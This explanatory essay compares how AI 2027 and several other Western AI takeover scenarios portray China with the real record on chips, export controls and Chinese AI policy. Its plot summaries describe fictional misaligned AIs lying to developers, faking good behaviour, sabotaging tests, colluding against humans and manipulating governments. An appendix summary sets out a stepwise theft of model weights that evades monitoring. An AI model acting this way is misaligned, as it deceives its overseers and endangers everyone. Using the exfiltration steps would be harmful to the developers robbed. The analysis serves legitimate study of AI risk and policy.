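# How Western AI takeover scenarios portray China, and how the portrayal compares with the record

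## What are AI takeover scenarios, and why is China in them?

An AI takeover scenario is a dated, step-by-step story in which AI systems end up with power that humans cannot take back. People who work on AI safety write most of them. The AI is usually misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. It becomes better than its developers at AI research, hides its goals, and gains control of computers, factories or governments before anyone stops it. In several of the best-known scenarios, the developers see warning signs but continue because they fear that China will overtake them if they pause.

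The most specific of these stories is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. It follows two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent, and has two alternative endings. In one of them, everyone dies. Kokotajlo had written a rougher scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in August 2021. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) centres on the race against China and is closer to a strategy paper than to a story. Joshua Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (February 2025) is short fiction, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares include a takeover story in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025).

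Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote AI 2027 as a story because, they say, claims about AI are often too vague to check. They tried to be concrete and quantitative, while accepting that the story shows one of many possible futures, and they compare the exercise to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. They wrote it one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (games in which people play the governments and companies involved) and comments from over 100 people. In November 2025 they added a note clarifying that the title refers to the year they had considered most likely for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Their median estimates were somewhat later.

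AI 2027 describes its forecast through the end of 2026 as more reliable than the rest, because that part extends existing trends in computing power and test scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and AI 2027 says the real pace could be about five times slower or faster. Most of its claims about China's chips, models and industrial policy concern the period through 2026, so errors in them should count for more than errors about late 2027. The track record of the 2021 scenario is self-assessed. AI 2027 credits that scenario with several correct predictions, including sweeping export controls on AI chips, and concedes that the scenario got many things wrong.

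### The rival's part in the plot

Every takeover story has to explain why nobody switches the thing off. In AI 2027 the question comes to a head when OpenBrain's researchers find that their AI has lied to them about interpretability research, the attempt to read what goes on inside a model. The company could go back to a weaker and safer model. But the evidence is speculative, if frightening, and China is only a few months behind. (Kokotajlo and colleagues give a second motive too: the executives and defence officials who make the decision would lose a lot of power by slowing down.)

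A close rival can make ordinary caution look like defeat. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that OpenBrain has to pause for six months to find out whether its AI is dangerous and to fix it. If DeepCent is two years behind and both companies otherwise move at the same speed, OpenBrain loses a quarter of its lead. If DeepCent is three months behind, it catches up halfway through the pause and is three months ahead by the end.

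A few months also matter more in these stories than they would today. At one stage in AI 2027, the AI makes research on algorithms 25 times as fast. Three months then bring about as much progress as six years at the old pace, at least until diminishing returns set in. Theft is therefore important in the story, because a Chinese spy who copies OpenBrain's best model removes much of the lead overnight.

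The rival has to be Chinese because US domestic policy can't remove a Chinese competitor. OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind it, about as close as DeepCent, but Washington can order them to stop, or merge them, as it does in the more hopeful ending. It has no such authority over a company in Hangzhou or Beijing.

After the decision to race, the misaligned AI also uses China to argue repeatedly for its own wider deployment in the military and the government. At that stage, fear of China is enough to make the argument persuasive, even if China does very little.

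### Four claims about China

To get from "there is a rival" to "we cannot stop", a story needs four claims:

1. China is close behind. The usual measure is model lag, the time between an American model reaching a level of ability and a Chinese model matching it. If the lag is longer than the pause, the leader can stop, look, and restart in front.
2. China wants the same prize. The prize is AGI and then superintelligence, AI far beyond any human. A China that spent its chips on putting ordinary AI into factories and hospitals would not pick up the lead that the Americans had dropped, or would pick it up slowly.
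3. China would not stop. Chinese developers might see the same warning signs in their own models, and Chinese officials might be frightened by them.
4. China cannot be bargained with. Even a government that would race if left alone might accept a halt on both sides, provided that each could check on the other.

If any one of these claims is dropped, the American developer has a way out of the race. The last claim can mean that no agreement is possible, or only that none arrives in time. AI 2027 depends only on the second, weaker version, which is much easier to defend. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect the race to end in war, a deal or what they call effective surrender, and their hopeful ending includes a deal, but only after both countries have superintelligent AI.

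The warning signs also have to be ambiguous, because if the decision-makers were sure the AI would kill them, they would gain nothing by building it before China did. Even then, stopping alone would not save anyone if a Chinese developer went on to build something equally dangerous. So for a reader who thinks the danger is very high, the size of China's lag matters less, and the outcome depends almost entirely on whether China would stop or could be persuaded or forced to.

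The plot depends on what Americans believe about China, even if they are wrong. A president who mistakenly thinks China is three months behind will race just as hard as one who is right. The story could therefore be a reasonably good forecast of how Washington would act even if all four claims about China were false. Evidence about China tests the portrayal directly but the forecast only indirectly.

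### Chips, weights and other terms

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. They measure a training run by how many arithmetic operations it takes. Kokotajlo and colleagues put the figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10^25. Developers train and run models on AI accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend 910C.

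Accelerators vary widely in processing power, so analysts measure a mixed stock in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would match it. American regulators use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of roughly 16,000.

Both measures can mislead because they leave out memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies it with data. Without enough HBM, manufacturers cannot turn finished processor dies into usable AI chips. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, has fewer processing cores than the H100 but good memory, so its H100e figure understates how useful it is for running models.

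A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, and anyone who has the file containing them can run the model. In AI 2027 the file is several terabytes, small enough that spies can hope to steal it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run, so nobody needs to steal them. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires access only to those outputs, and the copy is usually imperfect.

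### The Chinese companies and the state

These are the real organisations behind the invented DeepCent and its suppliers:

- DeepSeek is a start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. Its R1 model of January 2025 put Chinese AI on front pages abroad.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi.
- Zhipu, a start-up with roots in Tsinghua University, makes GLM.
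- Xiaomi, the maker of phones and cars, develops a family of models called MiMo.
- Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, builds its own models and is a large buyer of chips.
- Huawei, the telecoms company, designs the Ascend accelerators, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's.
- SMIC is the contract manufacturer that makes advanced chips for Huawei.
- CXMT makes memory chips and leads the Chinese effort to produce HBM.

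No single ministry runs AI policy in China. The Politburo, at the top of the Communist Party, sets the direction, and the State Council is the government's cabinet. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how the lead role below them has shifted between agencies. The Ministry of Science and Technology coordinated the national AI plan of 2017. From 2020 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, dominated with rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. After ChatGPT appeared, the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, gained influence. It was the second signatory of the generative AI rules of July 2023, and signature order is a fair guide to rank in Beijing. The paper leaves open which agency has led since early 2025. A newer body, the China AI Safety and Development Association, presents itself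 as the counterpart of other countries' AI safety institutes.

### US export controls, October 2022 to late 2026

The chip shortage in these stories is based on real US export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, requires licences for chips above set performance limits and for sales to companies on its Entity List. Its rules can also cover goods made abroad with American technology. According to *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the government first blocked chips, then the machines that make them, then the components of those machines. The entries up to August 2025 follow the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) unless another source is cited.

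- October 2022: The Bureau restricts advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and chipmaking tools. Nvidia brings out the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips. DeepSeek later uses the H800.
- October 2023: New limits based on total processing performance and on performance density catch the A800 and H800. Nvidia responds with the H20 and two other chips.
- December 2024: The Bureau adds HBM to the controls, extends them to more foreign-made goods, and puts 140 more Chinese and China-linked organisations on the Entity List.
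- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts the world into three tiers for chip sales and controls the weights of the most powerful closed models. The Trump administration announces in May that it will not enforce the rule.
- April to August 2025: Washington halts sales of the H20, reverses itself in July, and in August approves sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. (The Congressional Research Service dates the halt to May; Becher, in *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*, puts it in April.)
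- November 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspends for one year a rule that had extended its restrictions to affiliates of listed companies.
- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opens the way for Nvidia's H200, a stronger chip than the H20. Officials now judge applications case by case instead of presuming denial. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers, and an American laboratory must test samples first.
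- November 2026: A rule in force from the 19th reaches chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. As National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, sellers need a licence if they know that a data center anywhere will give such companies more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with some exceptions, and the Diffusion Rule formally goes.

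How much the early rules hurt is debatable. Singer and Sheehan think the 2022 controls had a modest effect, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the limits.

The H200 episode fits the scenarios poorly. In July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and in November it said that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. Meanwhile about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters figure cited in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Beijing had restricted the imports to push its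 companies towards domestic processors. A government desperate to close the gap this year would presumably have let the chips in, though one building up Huawei for a longer race might not have.

The United States and China now also bargain over the controls. Under the truce Trump and Xi reached in 2025, Washington was to hold off on new technology curbs while China kept supplying critical minerals, according to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*. The November rule came out the week the two men met in Shenzhen, and Beijing threatened countermeasures. The truce expires on 10 January 2027.

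## What does China do in AI 2027?

For about the first year of AI 2027, China does very little and is mainly something OpenBrain worries about. In late 2025 the company is in arms races with both China and other American developers, and it concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research because that helps in both. Early in 2026 its executives start to think about the theft of their new model, Agent-1. The model makes research on algorithms 50% faster, so a Chinese developer with a copy of the weights could speed up by nearly as much. OpenBrain's defences at the time would stop only a low-priority attack by a capable hacking group.

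### Mid-2026: the General Secretary changes his mind

China starts from a weak position. Export controls and a lack of government support have left its developers short of chips, and the country has about 12% of the world's AI compute, from a mixture of smuggled, legally imported and domestic chips. DeepCent does impressive work with its share, but its models are about six months behind OpenBrain's best. AI 2027 argues in a note that release dates can understate this gap. DeepSeek released R1 only a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1, but OpenAI had probably had a model about as good as R1 internally for months.

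The lack of support is the General Secretary's choice. He has long preferred manufacturing, wants to avoid what he sees as American post-industrial decadence, and is suspicious of software companies. The Party has still pushed hard on semiconductors throughout. Hawks in the Party now warn him that he can no longer ignore the race to AGI, and he gives in and commits fully to it.

Nationalization then happens in stages. At first the companies share only ideas, because they are busy finishing their own projects. By the end of 2026 they are sharing model weights and dividing up the work, so that one data center might train a new model while another produces training data for it. Over about a year, all the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent.

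The state also builds the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), a secured site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant with a huge data center, offices, and housing where the researchers will eventually live. Tianwan has enough power for the world's largest single-site cluster, but China needs at least another year to fill it with chips, and one or two American companies will still have bigger clusters spread over several locations.

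Even the Chinese state in AI 2027 can't take all of the country's AI compute. In mid-2026 the collective uses almost half of it, and over 80% of new chips go to the CDZ. The rest runs things like recommendation algorithms, sits in clusters too small and scattered to be useful, or is on order for companies that don't want to hand all of it over. That reluctance is about the only sign in the story that a Chinese company might have interests of its own. It doesn't last, and by the end of the year more than 90% of new chips go to the national project.

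China is still falling behind on algorithms because DeepCent's weaker models help less with research. Some Party members discuss blockading or invading Taiwan. The intelligence agencies work on a plan to steal OpenBrain's weights.

### February 2027: the theft of Agent-2

Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years and regularly steal algorithmic secrets. The model weights are harder to steal because the file is large and sits on a well-guarded server. The planners think they can steal weights perhaps once, since OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. The leadership decides to wait for a better model instead of taking Agent-1 now, even though they may not be able to steal the better model when it arrives.

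Agent-2, the better model, can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research on algorithms. About 200 researchers and 50 American officials know what it can do, and several spies are among them. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that such spies are often coerced, for instance because they have family in China.

An appendix to AI 2027 sets out the theft step by step:

1. An insider with administrator credentials, who may be willing, coerced or unaware, gives the attackers a way in.
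2. The attackers copy about 100 gigabytes, or 4% of the weights, from each of 25 servers that are running Agent-2. Together the pieces make up the full 2.5 terabytes.
3. They hold each server below 1 gigabyte per second, in a data center that can send out roughly 100, so that no large spike appears in the traffic.
4. They send the weights out in encrypted form, because decrypting them on the spot would probably raise an alarm. Their access to the servers has also given them the key, and they decrypt the file in China.

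Each piece takes less than five minutes to leave, and the whole operation takes under two hours. By simple arithmetic, 25 servers sending at once at those speeds would use between 8% and 25% of the data center's outgoing capacity, which might well attract attention. The authors allow for this by having the attackers fool the live monitoring or switch it off. An AI that watches network traffic does notice the transfer, but too late to stop it. (Russia tries to steal the model too, and fails.)

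The US President retaliates with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little serious damage because 40% of China's AI compute is now in the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ), cut off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

DeepCent first uses the stolen model, Agent-2, to improve its training code, which is slow and prone to failure. The code has to run on a mixture of mostly weaker chips, many of which can't use Nvidia's software. Fixing it takes a lot of effort and testing, which Agent-2 is well suited to, and within a month or so DeepCent uses its chips almost as efficiently as the Americans use theirs. But OpenBrain still has about twice as much compute.

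### August 2027: two months behind

By August China has 10% of the world's AI compute. OpenBrain alone has 20%, and American companies together have 70%. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. AIs make DeepCent's research on algorithms 10 times as fast and OpenBrain's 25 times as fast. China's one advantage is centralization. AI 2027 credits DeepCent with the full 10%, which is a bit generous. According to a note by Kokotajlo and Lifland, the CDZ has 60% of China's compute and DeepCent uses another 15% elsewhere, which together make 7.5% of the world's compute.

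The theft cuts China's lag behind OpenBrain from six months to two, but the gap in research progress grows because OpenBrain's work speeds up. During 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic research 1.5 to 2 times faster, so a six-month lead equals nine months to a year of research at the ordinary pace. By June 2027 OpenBrain is working at 10 times the ordinary pace, so a two-month lead equals 20 months of research, and at its August pace the same lead equals about four years.

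China is also running out of ways to copy OpenBrain's work, so DeepCent has to train its own models from here on. OpenBrain has closed many of its fast outside connections, and a second theft of the same kind would take more than three months. One spy, who is not a Chinese national, is still passing on algorithmic secrets in the summer, until the White House catches the spy by wiretapping OpenBrain's staff. New export restrictions will probably widen the gap in compute.

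In Beijing, the doves want to try again to steal the weights, perhaps by physically getting into a data center, while the hawks want action against Taiwan. The Chinese government is afraid of losing the race, so it also sounds out American diplomats about an arms control treaty, but the overtures fail.

American diplomats have also been considering a treaty, including a joint halt to research if someone finds evidence of AIs going rogue. But the US government would rather extend its lead, and it asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centers as a last resort.

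In October the *New York Times* publishes a leaked memo which argues that OpenBrain's latest model, Agent-4, may be working against the company. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China, India, Israel and Russia join in. It is unclear how sincere China is at this stage, because its propaganda bots have already been trying to turn Americans against AI, and a pause would help China, which is behind. OpenBrain's oversight committee, made up of company leaders and government officials, then votes on whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has a separate ending for each result.

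### The race ending: an offer refused

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and the General Secretary is desperate for a slowdown on both sides. He understands that sufficiently advanced AI could let the United States bring down his government. Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him with their arguments about misaligned AI. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty to pause, and most Americans want their government to negotiate.

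In November, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", and he agrees with them. In September, the argument against a pause had been that China was only two months behind and might take the lead. Together, the two arguments rule out a pause whether China is gaining or falling back, and no Chinese offer could have answered both.

In AI 2027, China's DeepCent-2 is somewhat better than humans by early 2028. It recognizes what OpenBrain's Agent-5, the American AI, is doing because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two AIs have different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Agent-5 persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs argue in Beijing that the United States is doing the same. Both governments set up special economic zones where AI directs the building of factories and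 robots, and new weapons accumulate on both sides.

In 2029 the two sides sign a treaty to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. It is actually a compromise between the two misaligned AIs, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone. China gets an agreement about two years after the General Secretary asked for one, and by then the AIs are the real negotiators on both sides.

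### The slowdown ending: a hopeful fix

In the slowdown ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and goes back to a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. It loses its lead as a result, and by December 2027 the two countries have AIs of similar ability. But the President has shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sold most of their compute to OpenBrain, which now has about five times as much compute as DeepCent.

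The Chinese leadership fears that this advantage will become insurmountable. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a merged international project and an inspection body like the one for nuclear energy. Engineers on both sides suggest ways to check compliance, such as having inspectors make sure that registered chips stay switched off or attaching devices that report what the chips are doing. Each side would assume that the other had a few hidden clusters, but that might be tolerable in the short run, because a cluster with 5% of the old compute could do research only about 5% as fast.

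Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that the devices would detect cheating, so they do nothing. Washington tightens export controls again.

DeepCent now faces a decision like OpenBrain's. It knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that DeepCent-1 is misaligned in the same way. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so it looks for a quick fix that barely reduces performance. Hundreds of experts in both countries claim to have one. DeepCent has even less expertise in aligning AGI than OpenBrain had that August, and OpenBrain had only about ten specialists on its secret project before it brought in outsiders. Everyone in the room thinks one method is likely to work. In what AI 2027 describes as wishful thinking, the Party orders DeepCent to use it, but the method fails.

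The Chinese leaders look foolish here, but they also have fewer options. OpenBrain could absorb a delay of a few months because the government then gave it five other companies' chips. DeepCent has no such reserve because the state has been giving it nearly all its chips since 2026.

By February 2028 OpenBrain is pulling ahead again. American cyberattacks and China's precautions against them slow Chinese progress by 40%. OpenBrain's new AI, Safer-3, lays out several strategies for the President. He chooses one called "We win, they lose" over a deal that would give both sides more time to be careful.

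At a summit in June, the Americans tell the Chinese that DeepCent-2 is probably faking its good behavior, and offer to prove it if given access to the weights. The Chinese leaders suspect a trick and decline. They do agree to American-designed tests, which older Chinese models will build and run in China's own data centers. DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suggest that it sabotaged the tests, and the talks stall.

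A month later, DeepCent-2 secretly approaches Safer-4, the next American model, and admits that it doesn't care about China. It wants to accumulate power and compute and work on interesting research tasks forever, and it regards the Chinese population as an annoyance. The two AIs divide up the resources of space, with most going to Safer-4. DeepCent-2 will even let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state in return for a few percent more of those resources. They also draft a public peace treaty that seems to give both countries nearly everything they want. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House. The Chinese government learns only about the treaty and signs it.

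Around 2030 large pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the Party's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. Drones help carry out a bloodless coup, which is followed by elections. China joins a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control. AI 2027 presents this as the more hopeful ending, and for most people in the story it is. It also shows that the General Secretary in the race ending was right to fear for his government.

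### China as the side that wants a treaty

China seeks an agreement more than once in AI 2027, but the scenario's own summary omits both its overtures in August 2027 and the General Secretary's offer in November. The summary does include the theft of model weights, the Centralized Development Zone (CDZ) and the pressure of a rival a few months behind. Its closest reference to China's proposals is a general remark that a country with a decisive lead will prompt others to push for a deal.

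In the full story, China approaches American diplomats in August and joins the calls for a pause in October. It then offers major concessions in one ending and seeks a mutual slowdown in the other. China is the weaker side through 2027, apart from a brief period of roughly equal ability in the slowdown ending. This explains much of its behavior, since a freeze would keep the gap from growing. The August approach comes six months after a major theft, and an American official could reasonably suspect that it was an attempt to buy time.

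The November offer is harder to dismiss, because by then the General Secretary is afraid of the AI itself as well as of the Americans. But AI 2027 gives no terms. The reader never learns what the concessions are or whether they include inspections. That matters, because in the other ending the one concrete request for access ends in a refusal. (It was a very large request, and the country making it had spent months trying to sabotage DeepCent.)

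In AI 2027, China is close behind the United States and wants superintelligence. It won't stop alone, but it would probably stop if the Americans did. Before the vote, and in the race ending after it, the American government is the one that shows no interest in negotiating. In the slowdown ending, both governments share the blame, at least in December 2027. The story is therefore a poor source for the argument that Chinese ambition makes a pause impossible.

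### Decision-makers without names or institutions

Nobody in AI 2027 has a name, but the Americans at least have institutions. The President hears from the National Security Council and the Department of Defense. Congress issues subpoenas, a newspaper prints a leak, voters answer polls and a committee splits 6–4. The notes break down the group with access to Agent-2 by department, including the number of officials from the Department of Energy.

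AI 2027 depicts a Chinese General Secretary, hawks, doves, spies and, eventually, some frightened safety researchers. It shows no disputes among ministries or regulators. It gives DeepCent no chief executive who might resist the merger, and no safety team that finds a problem and has to persuade a boss. The Chinese public hardly appears, apart from the protests of 2030.

AI 2027 describes Chinese decision-making in little detail, which is partly fair. Americans make the choice that separates the two endings, outsiders know less about how Beijing makes decisions, and inventing Chinese committees might only make the forecast look better informed. But the lack of detail makes the Chinese state seem more decisive than the American one. An industry merges because one man changes his mind in mid-2026, and the country's position changes because he is frightened in November 2027. The safety researchers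 who frighten him appear in a single sentence, with no indication of where they work, what they found or how they got to see him. Whether Chinese warnings would reach someone who could act on them may be the main question, and the story assumes they would.

The Chinese AI is described in similarly little detail. In the race ending, its goals help shape the future of the whole solar system, but Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a note that they left out the details because this "didn't seem important". The details probably don't matter for humanity's fate, since either AI would be fatal. The slowdown ending does describe DeepCent-2's goals, but they sound much like Agent-4's, and DeepCent-2's Chinese training seems to have made no difference to them.

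### Disclaimers and later changes

DeepCent represents several Chinese companies, not just DeepSeek. Kokotajlo and Lifland say that they consider DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others to have strong AGI projects, and that they invented one company to avoid singling any of them out. As a result, readers see one leading laboratory where China has several competitors, and the 2026 merger seems a smaller step than it would be.

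AI 2027 also says that its story is not a recommendation and expresses hope that the events it depicts do not happen. An appendix calls slowing down a better choice than racing, but says it does not endorse many of the other decisions in the slowdown ending.

The note added to AI 2027 in November 2025 concerns the date of AGI and does not change the scenario's account of China. In the mid-2026 passage, China still has 12% of the world's AI-relevant compute and is still six months behind the leading American lab. The portrayal of the General Secretary is also unchanged.

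*Why America Wins*, a later post from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, describes the scenario's China as having 15% of the world's compute, somewhat more than the 12% or 10% in the story itself. China puts 10 of those 15 percentage points into one national project, while the leading American project would have 15–20%, a modest lead. DeepSeek, by contrast, barely has 1%. On these figures, the threat in the story comes mostly from the General Secretary's decision to pool the chips. Without it, OpenBrain's closest Chinese competitor might have a tenth of DeepCent's compute.

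## Do other scenarios give China the same part?

Most other scenarios that give China a part include a shortage of chips, but the rest of its role varies a good deal. In one, China overtakes the United States and keeps its AI under control. In another, it takes the lead through theft but gains very little from it.

Four other scenarios describe China in enough detail to compare. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) goes year by year from 2022 to 2026. *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* replies to AI 2027, keeping most of its technical assumptions but changing the politics, so that superhuman AI does not arrive this decade. *A 2032 Takeoff Story* (romeo, 2025) is a slower forecast by Romeo Dean, a co-author of AI 2027, who wrote it in three days and calls the endings weak. *Europe 2031* (Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a US-China race in which Europe is the loser.

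| Story | China's compute | Central control | Attitude to AI risk | Readiness to negotiate | Takeover without China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | 12% of the world's in 2026, 10% in August 2027 | One national project | Leaders grow frightened but won't stop alone | Seeks a treaty several times | Fear of China is a main reason nobody pauses |
| *What 2026 looks like* | No figure; a "chip battle" with the US by 2024 | The Party rules its own part of the internet | Not described | Not described | Takeover comes in an unfinished part; the published part doesn't need a race |
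| *An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline* | Almost all old or smuggled chips | Pools resources to overtake the US | No caution described | Only a hope at the end | No takeover by the end of 2027 |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | A fifth of America's around 2029; ahead by 2034 if progress is slow | Subsidized national champions, later centralized | Works hard on alignment once ahead | Signs a deal in 2033; both sides cheat | Yes, if progress is fast |
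| *Europe 2031* | About 11% by power use today, 15% by 2031 | A few people in Beijing decide | Bans open frontier models, as the US does | Middle powers might mediate | No takeover |

The agreement about chips is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five texts are closer to variations on one estimate than to five independent estimates. Kokotajlo and Dean both worked on AI 2027, and the "Optimistic" timeline borrows AI 2027's technical assumptions. Europe 2031 comes from a different group, but its *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on the AI Futures Project's earlier forecast and follows the project's forthcoming work in giving China 15% by 2031.

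The percentages also depend on the unit. Juijn and colleagues measure compute by the electricity it uses, which gives China a share of about 11% today. They put the share at only around 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips do less computation per watt.

Dean's advice to other scenario writers helps explain why the Chinese state looks so unified in these stories. He suggests thinking mostly about companies in the United States and mostly about the leadership in China, unless the writer knows enough to reason about Chinese companies and the public too. This is sensible advice for a writer with little time, but following it will produce a centrally run China whether or not the country is run that way.

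### Propaganda in the 2021 story

What 2026 Looks Like depicts China using AI mainly for persuasion. By 2024 Western companies and political campaigns use AI to shape opinion, and China does the same "with more gusto". The Chinese Communist Party is pleased with its progress in assimilating Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and expects to be able to annex Taiwan safely sooner than it had previously estimated. By 2026 the internet has split into four territories, under the Western left, the Western right, the Party and Putin. Chinese chatbots are generally less advanced than the Western left's. The scenario includes no theft of a model, and no one in it cites a Chinese rival as a reason to continue developing AI.

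The chip battle in Kokotajlo's story does little to slow hardware down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that the real export controls came in late 2022, not mid-2024 as the story has it, and that the predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. So Kokotajlo was right about the controls, except for their timing, and has so far been wrong about the propaganda, which is most of what China does in the story. He later wrote that he had become a bit less worried about AI persuasion and wasn't sure why.

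The published story stops in 2026 because Kokotajlo found a takeover difficult to write. In his unfinished draft for 2027, the AIs take over, and he says this followed from the trends he was extending. Those trends are increasingly capable AI assistants and Western governments too polarized to act. They might be enough for a takeover without any race against China.

### If China pulls ahead

Dean's story begins with China about 15 years behind in lithography, the step in chipmaking that uses light to print circuits on silicon. In late 2026 the leadership realizes how poor its domestic chips are and raises government spending on the chip industry from about $40 billion a year to $120 billion. By 2034 Chinese lithography has caught up. China also relies heavily on robots to help build and run its chip factories. It has 200 million robots in 2032, against 40 million in the United States. A Chinese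 AI company then pays $500 for the processing power of one H100, while an American company pays $2,500.

After talking to experts, Dean has since moved his lithography timeline later. The pace in the story is now around his 30th percentile instead of his median.

The story splits in January 2033, when AI does all the coding at AI companies. If progress is then fast, the Americans are ahead and lose control. Chinese spies pass on the exact code and algorithms, but the model also depends on more than six months of training on user data, and China has no quick way to steal the weights. The leading American company spends two months working out how to make its next AI love humans, then goes ahead, partly because it fears that other companies have found or stolen the same method. Two of its American competitors had fully automated coding only about two months after it did.

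In AI 2027, competition from a Chinese company pushes the leading AI company to hurry. In Dean's fast version, competition from American companies can create that pressure. The US government could in principle order them all to stop, but it knows too little about what they are doing to make much use of that power. The new AI loves humanity for a time, but its values drift and it eventually converts the solar system into machinery for its own satisfaction.

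If progress is slow, China has time to use its factories and its larger number of researchers, and it takes the lead in 2034. The United States, now behind, plants backdoors in Chinese data centers and later attacks them with smuggled drones. China blockades Taiwan and strikes back with its own spies. Once its AI is far better at research than any human, China divides its resources about equally between capabilities and alignment for two months. By June 2035 it has a superintelligence that follows its specification, and the United States surrenders.

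China lets other countries keep their land and gives the rest of the world a share of outer space (5% of the galaxies in Dean's summary, 10% in the story itself). Kokotajlo told Dean that he found this ending plausible but worried about "much worse outcomes".

Dean does not think China is any more likely than the United States to prevent a takeover, so the slow version is not praise for Chinese caution. Fast progress favours the United States, which starts with more compute, but it leaves less time to learn how to keep AI under control. Slow progress helps China catch up and gives everyone longer to solve alignment. The pace of progress, much more than nationality, therefore explains both who wins and whether humans stay in control.

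China does negotiate in Dean's story. At a summit in late 2033, the two governments agree to keep humans in control of military AI and to ban some uses in biology and chemistry. Both then cheat in secret, and the agreement has no effect even though each knows from its spies that the other is cheating. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, by contrast, the two governments pass up a deal in December 2027, partly because they doubt that they could detect violations, and then sign a treaty in 2028.

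### A lead that is worth little

China in the "Optimistic" timeline is at least as aggressive as it is in AI 2027. It openly calls the competition a war, pools its resources, and easily takes almost every important breakthrough and set of model weights from American labs. By early 2027, DeepCent has a model, A1, that is somewhat better than its best human researcher, and China finally has an edge.

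Theft and central control don't lead to catastrophe in this scenario, because a small lead doesn't grow into a large one. Thousands of copies of A1 think so much alike that they are worth about ten extremely fast colleagues, and research speeds up only threefold. Neither country can get many more chips, because a war over Taiwan has wrecked the world's largest chipmaker. China eventually releases A1 as a business tool.

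The author does not think this timeline is the most likely future and offers it only to show that the one in AI 2027 is not inevitable. The story ends with the hope that two world leaders will sign a treaty to slow chip production, though nothing earlier in it suggests that either leader wants one.

### Dependence in Europe 2031

In Europe 2031, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities sets off a wave of ransomware attacks in 2027. The attacks ease when the United States and China both ban open-source frontier models. By 2030 both countries increasingly see their race as existential. According to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*, the United States leads in cognitive AI and China in physical AI, such as robots. China also offers credit across Europe to draw it away from Washington. In *White flag festival*, a scenario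 from the Dutch institute Clingendael, Beijing treats Russia similarly in 2029, imposing new conditions on its access to Chinese AI and robots.

The 2027 ban requires Beijing to restrict its own companies. The nearest real proposal is a one-sided US ban on Chinese open models, which the Trump administration was reportedly considering in July 2026 after Moonshot released Kimi K3 (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*).

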